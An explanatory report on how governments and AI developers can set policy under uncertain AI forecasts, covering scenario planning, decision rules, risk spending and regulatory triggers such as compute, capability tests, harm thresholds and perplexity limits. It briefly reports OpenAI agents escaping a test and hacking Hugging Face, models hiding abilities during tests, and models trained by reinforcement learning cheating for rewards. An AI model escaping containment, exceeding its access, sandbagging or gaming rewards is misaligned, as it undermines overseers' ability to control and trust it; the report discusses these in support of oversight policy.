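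Their most useful proposal is to set different standards of evidence for different kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. For process rules, a lack of evidence is a reason to act, because the rules produce evidence that companies may otherwise avoid creating. One American legal guide, for example, warns businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help an opposing lawyer in court.

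Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government AI institute. They describe the burden of registering a model unnecessarily as practically negligible. That is plausible for one form, but less so for a small company subject to all 15 measures, and an outside assessment can delay a release.

Many advocates of evidence-based policy want similar measures, including testing before release and legal protection for independent researchers who look for faults in AI models. The two camps still disagree about whether governments should impose costly restrictions before the evidence is available.

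### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning lets a government prepare without first agreeing on probabilities. Planners describe several possible futures and ask how a policy would do in each. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths AI could take. They assign no probabilities to these paths and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of them.

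| Path | Historical parallel | Software task AI completes half the time, mid-2030 | Problem solving | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Speed of airliners after 1960 | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Progress slows | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | 2 days | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | Moore's law for computer chips | 24 days | 4 | 3 |
| Progress accelerates | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 | over a month | 5 | 4 |

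The last two columns use an OECD scale on which 5 is roughly human level. The best AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 on both.

AI progress has already made part of this table out of date. The table's days appear to be 24 hours long, since doubling every seven months from about two hours in 2025 gives 24 of them by mid-2030. The "slows" path therefore reaches about 48 hours in 2030. In METR's results, leading models were at about 40 hours in November 2026, ten times the level in the "stalls" path. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for a plateau that begins after 2027. But a government that adopted these scenarios in February 2026 should have revised them by the end of the year.

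GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* is meant to give British government departments a shared baseline for testing their policies. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the scenarios as ranging from a take-off to slower progress with less disruption than expected. Testing a plan against several scenarios can show that it depends on one of them. For example, a three-year course that retrains office workers as programmers might help if progress stalled, but not if AI could do most programming by the time they graduated.

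Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare this approach to defence planning in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. The report recommends deciding in advance which developments would prompt a rethink, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach three weeks by about May 2027. The report also suggests timing each policy according to the evidence it needs. For example, help for displaced workers can follow observed job losses, while security measures should respond to what AI can do.

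A government cannot work out from scenarios alone how much to spend on preparing for each future. Choosing which futures are plausible enough to include also involves a rough judgement of probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

### How a rough range can settle a decision

Suppose a government can wait, adopt a rule that takes effect only if AI crosses a stated danger threshold, or impose strict rules now. The costs below are invented figures in billions of dollars, and they include harm from AI and benefits lost to regulation.

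| Policy | Cost if progress is slow | Cost if progress is rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Rule with a trigger | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| Strict rules now | 10 | 20 | 10 |

If p is the probability of rapid progress, the expected costs are:

wait = 100p

rule with a trigger = 3 + 32p

strict rules = 10 + 10p

Waiting has the lowest expected loss if p is below about 4%, the trigger does between 4% and 32%, and strict rules do above that. Two experts who put p at 5% and 30% should therefore both recommend the trigger, even though their estimates differ sixfold. The government can choose it without finding out which of them is right. More forecasting would help only if it could move the estimate below 4% or above 32%.

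Minimax regret is a way to choose a policy without using probabilities. The regret from choosing a policy is its cost minus the cost of the best policy in the same future. If progress is rapid, the trigger costs $35 billion and strict rules cost $20 billion, so the regret from choosing the trigger is $15 billion. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will choose strict rules, for which the maximum is $10 billion.

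This rule ignores probabilities even when people agree on them. If everyone put the chance of rapid progress at 5%, it would still select strict rules, although their expected cost is more than twice that of the trigger. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which policy the rule selects. Suppose the government could promote AI without any safeguards, gaining $12 billion if progress is slow and losing $150 billion if it is rapid. The largest regret from promotion would be $130 billion, so the rule would reject it. But the possible gain of $12 billion raises the largest regret from strict rules to $22 billion, while the trigger's stays at $15 billion, so the rule would now select the trigger.

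The costs matter as much as the probabilities. If officials could respond quickly enough to cut the trigger's cost under rapid progress from $35 billion to $25 billion, the trigger would be cheapest up to a probability of 58%, and it would also be the minimax-regret choice. If they responded late and the cost rose to $60 billion, it would be cheapest only between 7% and 15%. A government might therefore learn more from a drill testing its response than from another survey of experts. Incident reports and model registers also help by letting officials see the danger sign sooner.

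### Searching for policies that rarely fail

Robust decision making extends this comparison to hundreds or thousands of futures. It grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s over whether combat simulations that could not predict a war could still help people prepare for one. Analysts run each proposed policy through a computer model under many combinations of assumptions. They identify the conditions in which the policy does badly, revise it and test it again. They are looking for a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

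An early study compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together and neither. Researchers varied 30 uncertain inputs to create 1,611 futures, each consistent with the economic record from 1950 to 2000. The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two options. The combination usually beat the tax alone, except where climate damage was low or clean technology would spread easily without help. People with opposing views could then see which of their disagreements affected the choice and leave the others unresolved. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that such methods could repair relations between policy experts, decision-makers and the public.

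The method would be harder to apply to AI. It needs a model that connects policies to results, but existing AI risk models mostly cover particular attacks and leave out how defenders respond. Running a model thousands of times does not correct its flaws. Someone also has to decide what "tolerably well" means. In the table above, a limit of $40 billion on losses would allow either the trigger or strict rules, while a limit of $30 billion would allow only strict rules.

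Some preparations should be useful in almost any future. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that governments build the capacity to act early, expand their response if necessary and adjust it as conditions change. For example, a team that can test AI models is useful whether progress is slow or fast, although paying its salaries wastes a little money if no danger appears.

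### Precaution and the benefits it can cost

Taleb and colleagues' demand for evidence of no harm is a strong form of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that, taken literally, the principle forbids every option, because regulation creates dangers too. For example, a regulator could not ban a drug-discovery system without proving that nobody would die for lack of the drugs it would have found.

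The more precise maximin rule tells a government to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. In the table, that policy is strict rules, which cost at most $20 billion. Sunstein sees a limited role for maximin when officials cannot assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic and avoiding it does not cost too much. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense for people who care little about what they could gain above a guaranteed minimum, a condition that may not hold for AI.

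A policy that prevented the benefits of AI would also have a very bad worst case, because those benefits could be large. LEAP's median forecasts for deaths from three infectious diseases in 2050 were more than a million lower with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. If AI caused even a tenth of that difference, it would save more than 100,000 lives in that year alone.

The maximin choice depends on which catastrophes the analysts think to include. Suppose the government adds a future in which a natural pandemic strikes and medical AI could shorten it. Losses are $20 billion if the government has waited, $30 billion under the trigger and $150 billion under strict rules that held back medical AI. The worst case is now $100 billion for waiting, $35 billion for the trigger and $150 billion for strict rules, so the trigger is now the maximin choice.

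The possibility of extinction makes the problem worse. If only one policy could lead to extinction, maximin would reject that policy, however unlikely the outcome and however large its benefits. If every policy leaves some chance of extinction, perhaps from a pandemic that AI could have stopped, they all have the same worst case and maximin gives no reason to choose one over another. A government then has to estimate probabilities again to judge which policy makes extinction less likely.

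The economist Charles Jones has asked how much existential risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In a simplified version, a person cares only about expected years of life and expects to live another 40 years without AI, or 50 with it if they survive. Accepting AI would be worthwhile at up to a 20% risk of immediate death, since 0.8 × 50 = 40.

Few people would take that gamble, and they would often have a better option. *The AI Dilemma*, a post that extends Jones's analysis, allows for a pause to work on safety. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 5% and cost one year of the gain in lifespan:

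no pause: 0.9 × 50 = 45 years

pause: 0.95 × 49 ≈ 46.6 years

In this example, a 10% risk is acceptable if the only alternative is never having AI, but not if a short delay would halve it. The post allows for economic growth from sources other than AI, which further weakens the case for accepting a high risk. But if a pause reduced the risk only from 10% to 9%, the person would lose by waiting. Much of the argument about pausing AI therefore depends on how much progress safety research could make during a pause, which forecasts of extinction don't estimate.

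### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Governments can also pay for safety research and defences without restricting AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million:

value per person = $10 million × risk of death × share of the risk that spending removes

Removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year (roughly $300 billion for the United States) in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

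The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. By Jones's arithmetic, if such a catastrophe killed everyone, removing the whole risk would be worth $12,000 per person, or about $160 a year until 2100. For the United States, the total is roughly $55 billion a year. Removing only a tenth of the risk would be worth $5.5 billion a year. Even people who think AI catastrophe very unlikely could therefore support a substantial programme if they believed it would work.

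Nobody has a good estimate of how much risk safety research would remove. A government could spend $300 billion a year on it and remove almost none of the risk if there are too few trained researchers or the problem is too hard. Starting with a smaller programme and expanding it if the results are good would be more sensible than jumping to 1% of GDP.

Jones also cites COVID-19 as a comparison, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The precedent is weak because some of the lost activity came from people's own caution and the deaths were already happening, but it shows that a rich country can bear a cost of that size for a short time.

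In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention. An argument that counts all future generations would go too far, because it implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk. Democratic governments cannot adopt that as policy. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that such reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any probability, however small.

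### Slower adoption as a way to learn

A government can also reduce its uncertainty by controlling how quickly people adopt a technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that raises productivity but may cause serious damage. Society learns over time whether the technology is harmful, but industries that have come to depend on it may be unable to switch back. In this model, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as evidence of its safety builds up. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they do not pay for all the damage.

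Suppose ten industries could each gain $1 billion a year from an AI system. The system may have a hidden flaw that would appear within a year and cost each industry using it $20 billion. If only one industry uses the system in the first year, the other nine give up $9 billion in gains but avoid a possible loss of $180 billion. The delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above 5%, since 5% of $180 billion is $9 billion.

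Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. The gains society gives up by waiting a year are then small compared with the damage a much more powerful version could do once every industry depended on it.

Slow adoption works only if limited use reveals the flaw. Errors in a program that schedules operations would probably show up in the first few hospitals. But a pilot in ten hospitals would reveal little about whether the program's underlying model could help a terrorist make a virus. Slow adoption also gives no protection against misuse once a developer has published a model's weights, because a criminal can start using the model the same day a cautious hospital begins its trial.

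## How laws and company rules turn uncertain estimates into triggers

When experts' estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold, lawmakers can't usefully order a company to take precautions "once the risk is high enough". Instead, they attach duties to something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training. This works only to the extent that the measure rises and falls with the risk. The rule will miss dangerous models if the threshold is too high, and make developers of harmless models pay for unnecessary precautions if it is too low.

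### Training computation

The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any risks found, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone releasing such a model must publish a report on it, and developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

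Computation has one real advantage as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

The higher threshold now fits badly. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. California's definition of a frontier model also counts that later training, so on a literal reading it excludes most of the year's Claude models.

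Anthropic may still be covered by the law. A reply to the same post notes that Kaplan's statement is only about "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. One model above that threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the duties specific to each frontier model would not apply to its models below the threshold. The European threshold would still cover any Claude model above 10^25. Kaplan added that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, but did not say how much less.

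The mismatch will grow if the thresholds stay where they are. Bengio and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year implies that a model matching one trained today with 10^26 operations would need:

| Years from now | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
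| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Such a model would drop below even the European threshold in about 15 months on the faster trend and 40 months on the slower one.

Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but they would then regulate more and more universities and small firms. California's revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, which makes sense only if larger companies pose more danger.

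*backslashN's Shortform* is more pessimistic about international agreements, many of which would rely on inspectors watching the largest computing clusters. If training a leading model takes fewer than 10^26 operations, clusters too small for anyone to watch may soon be able to do it. That seems right for copying a known method but is less clear for inventing a new one, because the experiments before the final training run also need computing power.

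### Dangerous capabilities

Companies' safety frameworks mostly base decisions on what a model can do. Developers name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, and explain how test results will affect training and release decisions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test as a simulated attack in which testers measure how much the model helps novices. Such a test comes much closer to measuring risk than counting operations does, but it can take months, and companies release new models faster than that.

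Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with weapons that already exist, and Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it in the model's system card, published in September 2026. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and in November Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a step change in advance.

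A model can cross a threshold earlier than its developer expects. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, the current model scores 50, and each recent model has gained about ten points. The company will expect two more models before it needs stronger safeguards. If the next one gains 35 points, it will cross the threshold, and the company will learn this only after training it, perhaps after staff have started to use it. A threshold set well below the real danger point would leave room for such a jump, but would also cause more false alarms.

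Developers also need tests that a safe model will fail. They justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk cannot exceed some level, and a model's failure on an easy virology test is good evidence for that claim. If a model passes every available test, developers have no such evidence, even if the model is harmless. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, warns that leading models are close to this point. It considers testing models on unsolved problems as one remedy. That would restore an upper bound on mathematical ability, but solving an open problem in geometry reveals little about whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

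Even a good test leaves some risk. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. A model that passes still has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous:

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%

If the test flags only 40% of dangerous models because some recognise it and hide their abilities, the figure rises to 6.6%, though the company would see the same passing result.

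### Deaths and dollars

SB 53 also sets a threshold for harm, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful oversight, or a model evading control. Large developers must explain how they assess such risks and must report certain incidents to the state.

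This threshold is at least in the right units, deaths and dollars. But nobody can measure deaths before they happen, so in advance a company can use the number only to identify which risks to consider, and it must judge for itself whether a risk is material. Because the threshold applies only to single incidents, it leaves out harm that accumulates. If criminals used a model for 20,000 frauds costing $100,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

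Reporting rules that require actual injury also exclude near misses. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in California's SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As enacted, the law makes loss of control reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

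New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would probably have made the hack reportable. It required developers to report a safety incident if a model acted in ways no user had requested and this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, though it set a higher bar for critical harm than California's law, at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

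How lawmakers define a reportable incident therefore matters more than whether they set the threshold at 50 deaths or 100. States can also copy each other's definitions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a gap in the first state's wording can easily end up in all three laws.

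### Europe's duty to estimate the risk

European regulators have come closest to asking developers to estimate the risk itself. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign the code's safety chapter commit to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk and, under a separate measure (3.3), to model how the harm could come about. They must use methods that are at least "state of the art" for both.

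That phrase leaves most of the difficult choices open. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which methods qualify, so a developer could follow SaferAI and simulate attacks thousands of times, or ask a few employees to rate the risk, and argue that either method qualifies. The phrase also doesn't specify how to handle steps that succeed or fail together, a choice that can change an estimate more than a hundredfold.

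The code also lets developers express their estimates in words, such as "moderate", or in a matrix that sorts risks into bands of likelihood and severity, similar to the one in the British government's National Risk Register. Bands are easier to defend than exact figures, but they can group very different risks together. If one cell covers probabilities from 0.1% to 1% and losses from $1 billion to $10 billion, the expected loss of a risk in that cell could be anything from $1 million to $100 million.

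More importantly, a company does not have to base its release decision on the estimate. The code asks each company to define its own levels of acceptable risk in terms of a model's capabilities, and lets it add risk estimates to those definitions if it chooses. A company can therefore file an estimate and still decide on release by the same capability thresholds it used before.

Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. This would give the estimate consequences, but it would also require a government to state how many expected deaths a year from AI it will accept, and to trust figures that can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For now, the European duty is probably most useful for making companies write down their reasoning so that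 a regulator can question it.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under his proposal, no developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

Perplexity has some advantages over a set of exam questions. Lorica says it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, and Kaplan agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers can also measure it before they teach the model to do anything useful or dangerous. Mowshowitz calls it a good candidate to be one of several measures.

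Kaplan mainly objects that a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit set between their losses would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measured loss on different data and ran the capability tests in different ways, so the exact gaps mean little.

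Kaplan also expects that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A company that cannot improve its model's predictions will rely more on rewarding the model for finishing tasks. A model trained this way may learn to cheat for rewards, in which case the limit would slow one source of risk but speed up another.

Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to some of the text it must predict, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Milder tricks also work. Suppose a model normally gives the right token a probability of 1 in 5, so that its perplexity is 5. If its developer makes it give the right token a probability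 of e^−1000 once in every thousand tokens, the average loss rises by 1 and the perplexity rises to nearly 14. The model would look far less advanced but do almost everything as well as before.

Auditors who could read the training code would probably catch anything so crude. They would find it harder to judge a developer that had changed how it divides text into tokens, or had trained its model to predict several tokens at once, since either change could have an honest purpose.

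Larsen and colleagues also worry about progress that companies discover but do not use. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and a limit held for two years, developers would have an unused ninefold gain in efficiency. A company that broke the agreement, or a spy who stole the methods, could use all of it at once. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too, though this would be much harder to enforce. They still think OpenAI's proposal would do more good than harm, because the delay is worth having unless the later catch-up outweighs it, and because companies could amend a standard once they had one. This is a fair defence of using perplexity as a first step, but they also find it plausible that further training could already turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers.

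### Rules that can change

A fixed threshold is easy to understand and hard to manipulate after the fact, but whoever sets it has to guess what will be dangerous years later. Several kinds of rule are meant to reduce this guesswork.

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, its developer will apply stated safeguards or stop. Sixteen companies made such commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can all accept such a promise, since someone who expects no dangerous capability expects never to have to act on it. But the commitments depend on tests to show when a model has reached the stated capability, and Open Philanthropy also judged that these tests were not on track to fill that role.

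A required wait depends less on tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company built a new model every six months and each wait added three months, four models would take 36 months instead of 24. The delay would be shorter if the company did other necessary work while it waited. The rule targets the feedback loop in AI research and would give evaluators time to find dangers that nobody had listed.

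This approach still requires measurement, because someone has to decide when a model is "much stronger". If the test is a score, developers could release a series of models that each fall just short of the threshold. Larsen and colleagues note that delaying the use of models also lets unused capability build up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains more broadly that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to hastily adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

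Reporting duties change the evidence available for later rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, because companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks. This approach is less burdensome than a limit on training, and it is useful whether progress is slow or fast. But the Hugging Face hack showed that officials learn only about what the law's definitions cover. The Carnegie report therefore recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In November 2026, the state announced further plans for mandatory standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

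Companies can volunteer data too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the share of the company's AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures are more directly relevant to loss of control than training computation is, but a company can more easily define them in a flattering way. The share of research done by AI, for example, depends on what the company counts as research. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the figures from inside the company, which would help, especially if its competitors adopted the same definitions.

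Finally, lawmakers can schedule a review. The European Commission can change its computation threshold without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If adoption took two years, the efficiency trends above would leave the threshold between 4 and 36 times too high for the models it was meant to cover. Legislators still have a reason to keep this power, because companies could pressure a regulator that held it into changing the threshold. They could instead write a formula into the law that lowers the threshold each year unless they vote to stop it.

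### Whether any trigger tracks harm

There is very little evidence that any of these measures predicts harm. The most direct check on capability tests in biology is the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, which was too small to show whether high scores on virology tests mean much added danger. Published studies compare training computation and perplexity with other measures of capability, which gives even less direct evidence about harm.

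A regulator could collect better evidence by recording each model's computation, test results and perplexity, then waiting to see which models cause serious incidents, but this would take a long time. Suppose a trigger flags 20 of 40 models, and five of the 40 later cause serious harm, including four that were flagged. A trigger that flagged 20 models at random would catch at least four of the five 17% of the time, so this result would be only weak evidence that the trigger works.

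A trigger that works may also look useless. If developers put strong safeguards on every model that crosses a threshold, those models may cause no more harm than the others, and a critic could conclude that the threshold does not track risk. Reports of near misses and blocked attacks would help show whether the safeguards prevented harm or the models were no more dangerous to begin with, because a safeguard that stops an attack can still leave a record of the attempt.
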